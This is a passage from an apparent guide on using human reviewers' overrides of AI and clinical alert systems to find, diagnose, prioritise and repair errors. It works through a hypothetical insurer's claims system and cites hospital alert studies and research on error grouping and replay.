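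The researchers took all the alerts of one kind that the group's software showed between May 2015 and March 2017. In that time, 282 rules fired, and 120 of these had at least ten comments each, for a total of 36,369 comments. One researcher read a random sample of up to 50 comments per rule, 4,868 in all, and compared them with patients' charts and the rule's logic. A second researcher then assessed the conclusions.

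They classed a rule as broken if it had fired at least once against its own stated logic, and as improvable if it left out an important fact in the patient's chart. Of the rules they checked, 62 were broken, 13 were improvable and 45 were sound. The comments therefore led them to faults in 75 rules, or 26.6% of all those that had fired. Some of the broken rules may have misfired only rarely, since one instance was enough. But nobody checked the 162 rules with fewer than ten comments, so the true share of faulty rules could well be higher.

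One alert warned doctors when a patient on the heart drug digoxin had low potassium or no recent potassium test. Doctors objected that the tests were in the chart. The rule misfired whenever the potassium field contained a word such as "hemolyzed" instead of a number, and after the repair, weekly alerts fell from 977 to 474. Another alert recommended beta blockers to patients who already took one, carvedilol, because the rule had left out the drug class that included it. One doctor responded "You are stupid", but another pointed to the cause by writing "On carvedilol!!!!!!!"

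The researchers also tested three ways of choosing which rules to investigate first. Picking 20 rules at random would have turned up 12 or 13 faulty ones. Picking the 20 whose alerts most often drew a comment turned up only 8. A list of words and punctuation that suggested irritation found 16, and a simple statistical classifier, trained on comments a researcher had sorted by hand, found 17. The hospital group could read all the comments anyway, so it dropped the classifier. The team that maintains the rules now receives a daily email of the last 24 hours' comments, with the angry ones highlighted.

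These comments averaged 25 characters, slightly longer than "hidden leak, covered". They led to repairs because the investigators could open the patient's chart and the rule alongside them. A comment like "On carvedilol" is useless in a spreadsheet unless the reader can also look up how the rule classifies carvedilol. Reviewers can therefore keep their notes short if the software saves the input, the output and the version.

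The Riyadh results don't contradict this. About a third of the free-text comments there, more than 4,000, were meaningful, though many only recorded that a senior doctor had approved the order. One explained that a patient's refills had fallen out of step, so the prescriber was supplying everything at once. Curators need only one such comment to discover a fault, so free-text comments can be worth reading even when most are useless. But too few doctors write them for curators to tell how common a fault is, which they can learn from a good menu.

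#### Marking the error

Reviewers can also point to the part of the output that is wrong. For *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2026), Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong interviewed 11 radiologists and 10 AI experts in Thailand about software that marks suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays. The radiologists had all used such software for four years and read about 31 chest X-rays a day. They wanted to mark an output as right or wrong, show where the error was, and optionally add a short comment. They were particularly tired of repeated false alarms over nipple shadows, bones and heart monitor leads, which they recognised at once.

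The AI experts considered "right" or "wrong" too little to work with. They wanted the type of error, the part of the body and the likely cause, but they also expected doctors to ignore any form that slowed them down. One warned that one extra click becomes 100 for a doctor who does the task 100 times. Marking the location may be a reasonable compromise, because one click on a nipple shadow, for example, shows the curator where the error is and gives a good clue to its cause. The interviews only covered preferences, and nobody tested whether doctors would mark locations or whether curators could fix more errors as a result.

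In the claims office, the reviewer could click on the clause that the system cited. The click would save the clause and the document it came from, which her three-word note omitted. She could then choose from a short menu:

- used the wrong or an out-of-date document
- missed something in the file
- misread something in the file
- had the facts right but drew the wrong conclusion
- followed the rules correctly, but this case needs an exception
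- don't know

The fifth option matters because reviewers sometimes override a system that is working as its designers intended. In Riyadh, the assessors found that 80% of the sampled alerts had fired as their rules specified, yet most of the overrides were also appropriate. Repairing the software would not help in such cases, but changing the rule might. A comment box should follow for anything the menu doesn't cover, and it should be optional so that people with nothing to add don't type filler such as "Gjgfh".

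### When only overrides need a reason

Suppose the claims reviewer takes three minutes to write a complete record, and she must write one whenever she overrides the system but not when she accepts its output. She can then save three minutes by agreeing. This may well influence her when she has a doubt she would need to look into, though it will hardly matter when she is certain that a refusal is wrong.

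The kidney disease alert gave doctors a similar choice. They had to give a reason to override it, but could choose "remind me next visit" without one. They overrode it 742 times out of 1,243 and deferred it 182 times. In 18 of those 182 cases, they deferred it again at a later visit. Samal and colleagues suggest that these doctors may have been short of time, or may have used the reminder to avoid giving a reason. Doctors could also accept the recommended orders and then leave them unsigned, and they signed only about a third of the blood tests they accepted.

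The trial did not include a version of the alert that asked for a reason every time, so we can't tell how many doctors the requirement put off. Nearly 60% overrode the alert despite having to give a reason, so the requirement clearly doesn't stop most people who disagree from overriding. But an office that watches only the override rate would miss the people who disagreed but avoided giving a reason.

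It would be better to let reviewers override with one click and complete the record later, in time set aside for it, than to ask for a reason on every acceptance. Asking for those reasons would treat acceptances and overrides alike, but most of the answers would probably be some version of "looks fine". At five seconds each, the insurer's 9,720 acceptances a month would take 13.5 hours, almost as much as the 14 hours needed for complete records of all 280 overrides.

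### Judging the case before seeing the AI's answer

Another solution is to have reviewers record their own decision before seeing the AI's. DOCUEVAL, the document-assessment tool, requires this order, then displays the two evaluations side by side, highlights the differences, and lets reviewers flag faulty reasoning. Several of the Thai radiologists already worked in this order by choice. They formed a preliminary diagnosis from the X-ray, then looked at the AI's marks and rechecked the image wherever the two disagreed.

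The reviewer's first judgement shows whether a refusal changed her mind. An ordinary log can't show this, since an accepted refusal has the same entry whether she agreed with it all along or abandoned a correct decision because of it.

| First judgement | AI's proposal | Final decision | Entry in an ordinary log | What the first judgement adds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pay | Refuse | Pay | Override | She already thought the claim was valid |
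| Pay | Refuse | Refuse | Accepted output | She changed her mind after seeing the proposal |
| Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Accepted output | She reached the same decision independently |

In the second row, the system may have pointed out something the reviewer had missed, or she may have given way when she was right. Curators need to know which happened. The form could ask for a reason whenever her first judgement differs from the AI's proposal, whichever she finally chooses. Giving in would then no longer save her time, because it would take as much effort as overriding the system.

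The drawback is that somebody has to assess the whole case without help, which may use up the time the insurer bought the system to save. Reviewers might also enter a hasty first guess. The insurer could limit the practice to 500 random claims a month, but only about 20 of these would have wrong outputs, so a pattern would take several months to emerge. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated their tool on one academic paper and did not measure whether judging first makes reviewers more accurate or their findings more useful.

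### Why reviewers correct the case and move on

Even a well-designed form will stay empty if reviewers have no reason to use it. For the claims reviewer, the override has already solved the problem. Tucker and Edmondson (2003), in *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures*, call this first-order problem solving: the worker does what is needed to finish the task without addressing the cause. In second-order problem solving, the worker also acts on the cause, even if only by telling someone who could remove it.

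Researchers observed 26 nurses at nine hospitals for 239 hours and recorded 194 failures: 28 errors and 166 problems such as missing medicines, broken equipment or incomplete information. For 93% of the problems, the nurses did only what was needed to continue caring for the patient. One nurse who had run out of clean linen took some from another unit, including extra sets for her colleagues. This left the other unit with less, and she didn't tell the people responsible for the supply. Only 7% of the nurses' responses drew attention to a problem, although the researchers would count even a single remark to the right person.

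This wasn't for lack of commitment. The researchers followed ten nurses for a whole shift, and nine of them stayed afterwards, unpaid, for an average of 45 minutes to finish caring for their patients. The researchers had also chosen eight of the nine hospitals for their reputation for excellent nursing. The ninth, a small community hospital already trying to change how it worked, accounted for a third of the observation time, so the percentages may partly reflect the habits of one intensive care unit.

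Tucker and Edmondson blame three things that hospitals usually regard as strengths. Nurses take pride in coping alone, their units have no spare staff time, and managers leave nurses to run things themselves. In interviews with 12 nurses, 70% thought their manager expected them to deal with daily disruptions on their own. Workarounds took an average of 33 minutes of each eight-hour shift, which left even less time to report the causes. Most of the nurses the researchers asked also found it satisfying to get around an obstacle.

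Speaking up felt awkward even when the matter was trivial. A nurse on a cancer ward rang the intensive care unit's manager because one of the unit's nurses had left a specialised bed behind. She began with "I don't want to get anyone in trouble".

A claims reviewer probably has even less incentive to report problems than these nurses had. Missing linen interrupts a nurse's work and may do so again tomorrow, but a reviewer can correct a wrong refusal with one click, and the next one may go to a colleague.

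#### Pressure from above

Targets can make this worse. According to the EDPS, many Robodebt employees who were formally responsible for checking debt notices processed them without proper review, because internal targets rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy. Employees too rushed to check a notice won't have time to report flaws in the method behind it.

Between 2014 and 2019, public job centres in Poland used a profiling algorithm that sorted jobseekers into three categories, which determined how much help they received. Advisers could change the category, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. The EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. Anyone higher up who took the low number of overrides as a sign of accuracy would have been misled, because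 the number also reflected the managers' caution.

Reviewers may also be afraid of being wrong. If the claims reviewer overrides a refusal that turns out to be correct, the mistake is hers alone, but if she accepts a wrong one, she can blame the system. One radiologist in the Thai study thought that some doctors accepted wrong outputs because they were afraid to disagree with the AI. An AI expert in the same study believed that doctors more often trust these systems too little. Both could be right about different doctors, but the researchers didn't measure either tendency.

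Reviewers also adjust to what they think their employer wants. The EDPS describes an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. The professionals were no more likely to follow a system designed to be fair than an unfair one, and tended to put the company's interests first. An insurer that praises its staff for keeping payouts down should therefore expect more findings about claims the system wrongly paid than about claims it wrongly refused.

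Outsourcing can leave reviewers with no way to report findings to the team that curates the model. Large technology companies often hire subcontractors to check items flagged by their automated moderation tools, and the subcontractors' staff may have only seconds for each item. If the contract pays only for verdicts, a moderator who notices the same false alarm every day has nobody to tell. The subcontractor may also not want to report it, since fewer false alarms could mean less work to bill for. Similar problems arise when the reviewers are in-house but an outside supplier curates the model.

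### Paid time

Suppose that ten reviewers in the invented claims office work 150 hours a month each, which gives them nine minutes per claim. Keeping complete records for all 280 overrides would take 14 hours, less than 1% of their time. A repair like the one in the earlier example, which halved the errors, would be well worth that time.

But if the insurer judges reviewers by how many files they close, each finding they record lowers their count by a third of a file. Counting a completed finding as a third of a file would remove that penalty. A much larger credit might encourage reviewers to invent findings, and a target for the number of findings probably would too.

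Tucker and Edmondson estimated that workarounds cost a 200-bed hospital $256,000 a year in nursing time, and argued that time spent on causes would pay for itself. They also saw that managers were more likely to hear about problems when they were present on the unit. They didn't test the effect of giving nurses more time, so the case for paid time is still based on estimates.

### Protection from blame

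Aviation has long protected people who report problems. American pilots and air traffic controllers can send reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration. NASA removes the names before it shares the reports. The regulator normally waives penalties for people who promptly report an unintentional violation, unless it involved a crime or an accident.

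NASA's staff can phone a pilot with questions before they remove the pilot's name from a report, which they couldn't do if reports were anonymous from the start. An insurer's curator may likewise have to ask a reviewer which wording she checked. The reviewer can't be anonymous anyway, since the claims database records who changed each decision. The insurer can still keep her findings out of her appraisal and decide in advance that an honest override won't count against her if it turns out to be wrong. It should still correct her if she keeps misreading the policy.

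Managers can help by admitting their own mistakes and inviting people to raise concerns, as Tucker and Edmondson recommend. A written promise may not persuade anyone who has seen a colleague get into trouble. At the Polish job centres, protecting the advisers alone would not have been enough, because their managers were also afraid of the people above them.

### Replies to reviewers

Tucker and Edmondson interviewed a nurse who asked, "Where would my ideas go?" Another nurse recalled that colleagues on her floor had stopped suggesting changes because nobody seemed to listen. Studies of incident reporting in hospitals have found that doctors and nurses who believed managers did nothing with their reports also stopped reporting. Reporting increased at one hospital after it began to send out newsletters and discuss incidents at monthly departmental meetings.

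Individual replies are less common than newsletters. Researchers working for the UK's Department of Health compared 23 healthcare reporting systems that had published accounts of how they used reports to improve safety. More than 90% sent out newsletters or similar bulletins, but only 39% told the person who made a report what came of it. Ordinary hospitals may well do worse, since the comparison included only systems that had some kind of feedback to describe.

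Most of this evidence comes from descriptions of single programmes, with few controlled comparisons. A hospital that starts a newsletter may also hire a new safety manager that month, which makes it hard to tell which change produced the extra reports. Getting more reports also doesn't necessarily mean getting more useful ones. Replies would probably also encourage people who review AI outputs, but neither the Boston group's daily email nor the Thai interviews tested this.

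In the hidden-leak case, an automatic acknowledgement could tell the reviewer the same day who is handling her finding. After the repair, curators could tell her what caused the problem, when they fixed it, and that twelve other overrides had pointed to it. They should ask her to report any hidden-leak refusal she sees after that date, because she may be the first to notice if the repair has failed. Curators could answer all thirteen findings by sending the same message to the other reviewers who had overridden the error.

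## Grouping findings, finding the cause and setting priorities

If the insurer's reviewers complete their records, the curators receive 280 findings a month. Some duplicate another finding about the same claim, some are reviewers' mistakes, and few identify a cause with any certainty. Before anyone changes the system, the curators have to limit any continuing harm, confirm each finding, merge duplicates, and group the remaining findings by suspected cause. They then reproduce and diagnose the failure in each group and decide which group to deal with first.

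### Limiting the harm and confirming the finding

Curators can limit the harm before they know the cause. Once several reviewers have overridden refusals for hidden leaks, the insurer can send every such refusal to a senior reviewer until the investigation ends. This wastes some staff time if the reports turn out to be wrong, but several householders could lose money if the insurer waits for a diagnosis. The insurer may also have to stop using the system. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, points out that the AI Act requires deployers to suspend a high-risk system under specified risk conditions.

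An override shows only that a reviewer disagreed with the system. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies of prescribing alerts and found that the share of overrides that experts judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. For drug interaction warnings, it ranged from 0% to 95%. Some of the spread arose because the studies covered different hospitals and alerts. But curators who took every override as proof of a faulty alert would have been wrong about most overrides in some of these studies.

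Automatic scores need checking too. *Claim Automation using Large Language Model* (2026) describes a test in which a second language model scored a claims system's outputs on 1,500 cases. The researchers inspected the 81 lowest-scoring outputs by hand and found that a substantial fraction were not errors but differed from the reference answer only in wording or level of detail.

In *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026), the Chinese delivery company Meituan reports using a stricter procedure for its customer-service system. A language model from outside the company inspects the conversations. It receives the messages, the order records and the policy that applied at the time, but not the system version or any earlier quality scores, which could influence its judgement. A separate review then challenges the first analysis. Each case is labelled bad, expected, inconclusive, or failed (if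 the inspection itself broke down), and only bad cases can lead to retraining.

The insurer could do the same with a second human assessor, who would read the claim and the policy in force on that date without knowing what the system or the first reviewer had decided. The date matters because a refusal in February, before the insurer changed the leak clause, may have been correct.

### When reviewers disagree

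If the second assessor disagrees with the first, somebody has to decide what the right answer was. Written criteria help. In most of the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, doctors, pharmacists or nurses judged the overrides against criteria based on published guidelines and settled disputes by discussion. Their agreement ranged from 0.79 to 0.97 on the kappa scale, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. This shows that trained people can apply the same criteria consistently, though the criteria could still be wrong.

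Asking the AI again is a poor way to settle a dispute. Yorke had GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to the British prime minister into 21 policy topics, using eight setups with different prompts and output formats. For 191 questions, all eight setups gave the same label but disagreed with the human coders. Because every setup used the same model, their agreement was not independent evidence that the label was right. The result didn't show that the human coders were right either.

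Sometimes more than one label fits a question, but the coding scheme allows only one. One of Yorke's examples is a question about a women's refuge in financial crisis, whose residents risked homelessness after violence from their partners. The human coders and five of the setups chose "Law and Crime", while the other three setups chose "Social Welfare".

The insurer would face a similar problem if its policy covered leaks the householder "could not have seen" and a pipe dripped behind a removable panel. Two careful assessors could disagree about whether the policy covers that leak. The adjudicator should record that the policy is unclear and ask the policy's owner to decide what the clause means. Until then, neither "pay" nor "refuse" should be used as the right answer in the training data or the test set. The insurer still has to decide this householder's claim, but it doesn't have to treat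 that decision as a precedent.

Unresolved findings should stay in the monthly figures under their own heading, because removing disputed cases can make results look better than they are. When Yorke kept only the 908 questions on which all eight setups agreed, the main setup's accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.0%, although no labels changed.

### Merging duplicates and forming groups

Curators should merge reports about the same claim, because they describe one error, but they should count two householders refused for the same reason as two errors. *AutoNLU* (Sethi, Savenkov and colleagues, 2021) describes an early system that did this at Facebook, for the models that interpret requests to a virtual assistant. The system showed each failed request once, with the number of times it had occurred. In one example, "play baby shark" had failed 57 times because the model classified it as a music request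 when the correct category was media.

The next step is to group different cases that may share a cause. Suppose that the insurer's 400 monthly errors fall into two classes of 200:

- In class A, the system refuses a claim because it has read the superseded policy document. The insurer changed several clauses in the spring, so the hidden leaks are only one part of this class, alongside some storm and theft claims.
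- In class B, the system refuses a claim for lack of a receipt, although the file contains a bank statement that the policy accepts as proof of purchase. The prompt mentions only receipts.

Sorting these errors by subject would put leak claims from both classes together and split each class among leaks, storms and thefts. *ProbeLLM* (2026) warns of this problem when software groups failures by input text. Its method adds a description of what went wrong and compares failures with similar cases that the model got right. That comparison would also help the insurer. If the system had cited the old document in 210 refusals and 200 of them were wrong, the document would be a likely cause. If it had also cited the document in 5,000 correct refusals, curators would need to look for a more specific cause.

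#### How reliable is grouping by language model?

Language models can read hundreds of findings quickly, but there is no good general figure for how often they group them wrongly. In *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026) used a language model to describe about 7,000 wrong answers from 83 models and sort them into 17 categories. They then asked another model whether each error's assigned category or a random alternative fitted better, and it chose the assigned category 92% of the time. This doesn't mean that 92% of the errors were in the best category, because guessing would score 50% and a random alternative will often be obviously wrong.

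The categories describe what was wrong with an answer, not necessarily what caused it. An omitted detail, for example, could come from a vague prompt or a missing document. Still, the method can correct a false assumption about what is going wrong. On three tests known for demanding reasoning, about 44% of the errors seemed to be mainly something other than faulty reasoning, such as miscalculations or missing parts of the answer.

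Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) set a harder test in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*. They started with groups of questions on which a model was known to fail at least a third of the time, such as particular kinds of school mathematics. They then tested whether four automatic methods could describe those weaknesses from the individual failures. A scoring model, which agreed closely with a human judge, rated how well the descriptions matched the known groups on a scale from 1 to 5.

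Average scores ranged from 1.33 to 4.53. Showing a language model all the failures and asking what they had in common often worked well, scoring close to 4 or above in several tests. A more elaborate method that first clustered the questions by similarity never scored above 3.25. The researchers found that descriptions scoring 3 often left out key aspects and could mislead. They used a 2024 model to write the descriptions, so newer models may do better. They also checked only whether the methods found the known weaknesses, not how many false ones the methods added.

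The groups a language model produces are therefore best treated as suggestions. A curator can read ten or twenty findings from each group, along with some of the cases the model left out, before spending days on a diagnosis.

### Reproducing the failure

To reproduce an error, curators run the saved input through the same versions of the model, prompt and documents. One run may not be enough. Yorke repeated the main setup five times without changing its prompt or settings, and the label changed at least once for 65 of the 1,200 questions (5.4%).

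If an error appears in only one run out of five, a single replay will miss it 80% of the time. Curators would need 14 replays for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the error occurs with the old versions but never with the current ones, the curators should find out what changed before they close the finding.

### Finding the cause

Once curators can reproduce an error, they can change one part of the system at a time and see whether the error goes away. These are the main possible causes, with a test for each.

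| Suspected cause | Test | Result that points to it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewer's mistake | Ask a second person to judge the claim without seeing either answer | They reach the system's answer and can cite the current rule |
| Written policy | Ask two experts to apply the policy separately | They disagree, or both reach a result that the policy's owner doesn't want |
| Interface | Compare the stored output with what the reviewer's screen displayed | The output was right, but the screen hid or altered part of it |
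| Threshold | Compare the saved score with the cut-off | The score was reasonable, but the cut-off put the claim on the wrong side |
| Retrieved documents | Put the right document in by hand and replay the claim | The error disappears |
| Prompt | Reword one instruction and replay the claim | The error disappears |
| Labels | Ask an expert to answer similar training cases without seeing the stored answers | The expert's answers differ from the stored ones |
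| Training data | Look for similar training cases, then retrain a trial copy with more of them | There were few, and the trial copy also gets new cases right |
| Model | Give another model the same prompt and documents | It succeeds, while the current model keeps failing despite sound inputs and enough well-labelled examples |

The first six tests take fairly few resources, while retraining a trial copy can take many. For a class A claim, replacing the policy document changes "refuse" to "pay", while a new prompt about proof of purchase makes no difference. For a class B claim, only the new prompt does this. A curator should try both changes on several claims from each class, because a group may contain more than one cause.

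The replays must also include correct refusals, because a change that removes an error is good evidence of its cause only if it doesn't alter the correct answers. Telling the model to pay every leak claim, for example, would remove the hidden-leak error, but the model would then also pay for leaks that householders had ignored for months.

Jiang and colleagues use similar replays where feasible, varying the model, the policy and prompt, and the connected software tools independently. If they can't isolate the cause, they record several causes or "unknown". They don't assume that a policy change caused a failure just because both happened in the same week. Only faults they trace to the model lead to retraining, because otherwise the model might learn to work around a broken tool.

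AutoNLU used quicker checks in a fixed order. It first checked for a conflict between a handwritten rule and the correct answer. If there was none, it checked whether the training data contained the same request with a different label. If it did and the model was at least 90% confident, AutoNLU classified the cause as a labelling error. If the request didn't appear in the training data, it classified the cause as too little data. It classified all remaining cases as "unknown".

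Labelling errors were surprisingly common, and some were in the supposedly correct answers. Outside contractors often wrote these answers, and the set of labels could change faster than the contractors' instructions. The test for too little training data was crude, as Sethi and colleagues acknowledge, because the data might contain plenty of similar requests without an exact match. They report that the system automatically fixed 65% of 1,207 errors, but they had used those same errors to generate the new training examples. They didn't report how often the system identified the right cause.

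#### Systems that work in several steps

Some AI systems search for documents, consult databases and make several intermediate decisions before answering. *HPFA* (2026) defines the root cause of a failure in such a system as the earliest step that, if corrected, could produce the right result. For class A, that would be the search that returned the old policy. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes software that looks for the responsible step by rerunning steps and measuring how the final results change.

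Having a language model read the record and name the faulty step would be cheaper, but this hasn't worked well. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), every method did better than chance, but the models struggled to find details in long records. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), an overview of the field, says even the leading models in that test had "miserable" accuracy at finding the right step.

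Better scores on such tests could also mislead. *ReplayRCA* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) reports that always blaming the last step is right for 67% to 96% of failures in existing test collections. People's choice of the decisive step is also open to dispute, since correcting a different step might have worked equally well.

#### Causes outside the software

Replays can't reveal that a system is sending correct warnings to the wrong people. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* gives an example from the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, where a team screened about 1,500 alerts that interrupted hospital staff in the first half of 2023. Eleven of these alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Overrides held steady for eight of the 11 and rose sharply for the other three.

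A panel of more than 30 clinicians, managers and technical specialists discussed the most overridden alerts. It attributed the problems with three of the steady alerts to design and the problems with another to overlapping work between staff. The other four existed to meet regulatory requirements, so the hospital couldn't simply switch them off.

The panel didn't recognise one of the rising alerts, which warned that a patient's isolation precautions didn't match their infection. Technical staff found no fault in its logic and no recent change to it. Interviews revealed that the hospital had just stopped requiring everyone to wear masks, and that the alert interrupted bedside nurses, who considered such checks a job for infection control staff. Many of the nurses were also new. The team recommended sending the alert silently to infection control staff only.

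The full method therefore produced one detailed diagnosis from 1,500 alerts and brief opinions on eight other alerts. The team reports an improvement but gives no override figures after the change. Screening by overrides was a reasonable way to find alerts that annoyed staff, but it couldn't find errors that staff had accepted.

### Which class to repair first

Those accepted errors can reverse the priorities. The insurer's reviewers catch 180 of the 200 class A errors, because each refusal quotes a clause that they know has changed. They catch only 100 of the 200 class B errors, because they have to open the attachments to find the bank statement. Class A looks almost twice as large in the reports, but class B does five times as much unseen harm, with 100 missed errors a month compared with 20.

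The insurer needs to audit a sample of the outputs its reviewers accept to find this out. They accept 9,720 a month, and a random 500 would contain about one class A error and five class B errors.

| | Class A | Class B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Errors caught each month | 180 | 100 |
| Errors missed each month (unknown to the insurer) | 20 | 100 |
| Likely number in a sample of 500 | 1 | 5 |
| 95% interval for the share of accepted outputs | 0.04–1.1% | 0.4–2.3% |
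| The same interval as missed errors a month | 3–109 | 42–225 |
| Likely number in a sample of 2,000 | 4 | 21 |
| 95% interval for the share of accepted outputs | 0.08–0.5% | 0.7–1.6% |
| The same interval as missed errors a month | 8–50 | 67–156 |

The method behind a 95% interval captures the true rate in about 95 samples out of 100. With 500 outputs, the two intervals overlap, so the sample suggests but doesn't establish that class B is the larger hidden problem. Even if reviewers missed both classes equally often, six errors would split at least as unevenly as five to one about 22% of the time. With 2,000 outputs, the intervals no longer overlap, and chance alone would produce such an uneven split less than once in a thousand samples.

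The sample of 500 outputs also gives a rough catch rate. Its six errors suggest that reviewers miss about 117 a month, which puts the catch rate at 71%. But the 95% interval runs from 53% to 84%, so the insurer shouldn't give much weight to a change of a few percentage points from one month to the next.

At nine minutes a claim, rechecking 500 outputs takes 75 hours and rechecking 2,000 takes 300, a fifth of the reviewers' working month. The insurer could instead check 500 a month and combine four months' results, as long as nothing important changes in that time. Even 2,000 outputs would probably contain no example of a class that causes only two missed errors a month. The recheck also has to be better than the original review. If the auditors also skip the attachments, they will miss class B errors and underestimate the class that most needs attention.

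A targeted search finds errors faster than random sampling. Sethi and colleagues took the 10,000 requests their model was least certain about and another 10,000 at random. The uncertain requests included 5,620 failed tasks, compared with 1,394 in the random sample, although both counts came from an automatic measure of failure. But a targeted sample can't show how common errors are overall, and it misses errors the model is confident about. In a separate test, only 27% of the model's mistakes had an uncertainty score above 0.5.

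Jiang and colleagues split their detailed inspections among the most suspicious conversations, borderline ones, and some that look harmless or are rare. They divide the number of confirmed failures by the total number of conversations, including those nobody inspected closely, so the result is a lower bound on the failure rate if the confirmations are right. An insurer could likewise investigate suspicious claims to find new classes of error, but it should use only the random sample to estimate how many errors reviewers miss.

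If reviewers stay equally watchful, 1,240 wrong decisions get through in the year when curators repair class A from month 3, compared with 440 when they repair class B instead. If both repairs take the same effort, class B should therefore come first unless a missed class A error does a householder more than five times as much harm as a missed class B error. Reviewers may well ask for class A first, because repairing it would save them 180 overrides a month. In this case, class A needn't wait because the insurer can repair it quickly by replacing an old document. But where repairs compete for the same people, the number of reports is a poor guide to which should go first.

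## Changing the system and checking that the error is gone

The insurer knows what to change for class A, the refusals that rely on the old policy document, and for class B, the refusals that overlook a bank statement. Replacing the document and adding a line to the prompt might take an afternoon. Other causes take longer to fix, and any fix can fail or break something that used to work. So curators have to choose a change that fits the cause, then test it on claims they didn't use to design it.

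### Choosing a repair

The times below are rough guesses for an office like the insurer's. A medical device that needs a regulator's approval would take longer.

| Repair | Cause it suits | Speed | Reach | How to undo it | Main side effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Withdrawal, or rollback to an earlier version | A fault that came with the last release, or a dangerous one that nobody can explain yet | Minutes to hours | Every case | Switch the system or the newer version back on | Staff take over the work, or lose the last release's improvements |
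| Rule or filter | A recognisable kind of input that the system handles badly | Hours to days | Cases that match the rule | Delete the rule | It also diverts cases the system would have got right |
| Threshold | Reasonable scores with a badly placed cut-off | Hours | Cases near the cut-off | Restore the old number | Fewer errors of one kind, more of the other |
| Prompt or document | A missing instruction or an outdated text | Hours to days | Every case that uses the text | Restore the old text | Answers to unrelated cases may change |
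| Corrected labels | Wrong answers in the training data | Days to weeks | None until training | Restore the old labels | The new labels may be wrong too |
| New training examples | Too few examples of one kind of case | Weeks | None until training | Remove them | The model may see that kind of case too often |
| Fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) | A narrow weakness despite sound inputs | Days to weeks | Potentially every case | Return to the saved model | The model may get worse at other tasks |
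| Full retraining | Faults throughout the data, or a lasting change in the cases | Weeks to months | Every case | Return to the saved model | New errors in unexpected places |

Corrected labels and new examples don't help householders until someone trains a model on them. Training changes the parameters the model uses for every answer, so a fix meant for bank statements could also change decisions about storm damage. A rule that sends claims with bank statements to a senior reviewer affects far fewer decisions, but it doesn't make the model any better at handling those claims.

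Undoing a repair does not reverse the decisions it has already affected. If a bad threshold causes 50 valid claims to be refused before someone notices, those householders still haven't been paid. Correcting the original error doesn't reverse past refusals either, so the insurer should list every refusal since the spring that cited the old document and check each one again. If reviewers missed 20 class A errors a month for six months, about 120 householders on that list are owed a payment.

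Curators can also limit the damage with a quick repair while they work on a slower one. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic did this with a radiology program that its own staff had built. The program outlines arteries in the neck and at the base of the brain on CT scans, and specialists correct the outlines before anyone turns them into 3D images. During 2024, the program failed to produce an outline increasingly often. Specialists took a median of 44 minutes per scan when they had no outline, compared with 19 when they had one to correct.

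The specialists reported these failures, but each one looked unique until an annual review compared them. Many came from a new type of scanner. The program was failing on the large images and thin slices that these scanners often produced, not on the scanner type itself, since some of its scans went through without trouble. The team wrote a rule to exclude images larger than 512 by 512 pixels and slices thinner than half a millimetre, and developed a new model for the new scanners. Specialists still got no outline for the excluded scans, but they no longer had to wait for the program to fail, which had often taken over an hour.

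### Why reviewers' decisions are not ready-made training data

Reviewers' decisions can be used to train the next model, but somebody first has to check which ones are good enough to serve as labels. *Large Language Models for Adverse Drug Events*, an overview of software for detecting harmful drug reactions, recommends "accept/override" dashboards as an immediate priority because they turn false alerts into training data.

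Overridden claims are not a random sample of claims, or even of errors. Classes A and B are equally common, but reviewers catch more of class A, so a training set made of overrides would contain nearly twice as many examples of class A as of class B. All 280 overrides also change "refuse" to "pay", so a model fine-tuned on them alone could get every training case right by paying every claim. To prevent this, curators would have to add correct refusals, most of which are among the accepted outputs.

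But the accepted outputs also contain the 120 missed errors. Only 1.2% of the accepted labels are therefore false, but these cluster around the errors that curators want to remove. Suppose that all class B errors arise among 1,000 claims a month that arrive without a receipt. Reviewers correctly override 100 of these claims and accept 900, of which 100 are wrong. In this group, 11% of the accepted labels are false, nine times the overall share.

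The labels are even worse for the claims that matter most. If 200 of the 1,000 files contain a bank statement and the system refused all 200, the log now has 100 marked "pay" and 100 marked "refuse". A model trained on these labels would learn that a bank statement counts as proof about half the time.

The insurer could fix this by relabelling the 200 files. Software could pick them out, and an assessor who hadn't seen the earlier decisions could judge them in 30 hours, at nine minutes each. The overrides would still have been useful, because curators learned from them which files to look for.

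A click may not record a judgement about the output. Radiologists at the Mayo Clinic can accept, rework or reject the results of four of its programs. One week, Cook and colleagues noticed far more clicks than usual on a program that measures body composition. A new user who wanted results from a kidney-stone program had also been clicking on the body-composition results, which they didn't need. For three other programs, the team keeps the outlines that specialists have corrected and uses them to develop future models. These outlines are probably better labels than clicks, because a specialist has worked on the outline itself, though a specialist in a hurry could leave some of the program's mistakes in place.

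### Outcomes that nobody sees

An assessor can find the right answer to a class B claim by rereading the file. For other decisions, the right answer depends on what happens later, and the decision itself determines whether anyone finds out. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of bail. A judge has to release a defendant for the court to learn whether they would fail to return, so the defendants with known outcomes are not a random sample.

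D'Amour met the same problem as a graduate student, while advising a company that made small loans (*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour, 2025). When the AI system would have rejected someone the loan officers approved, he could check its prediction because the company knew whether the person had repaid. He couldn't check the system's predictions for people it would have approved but the officers refused, because they never received a loan.

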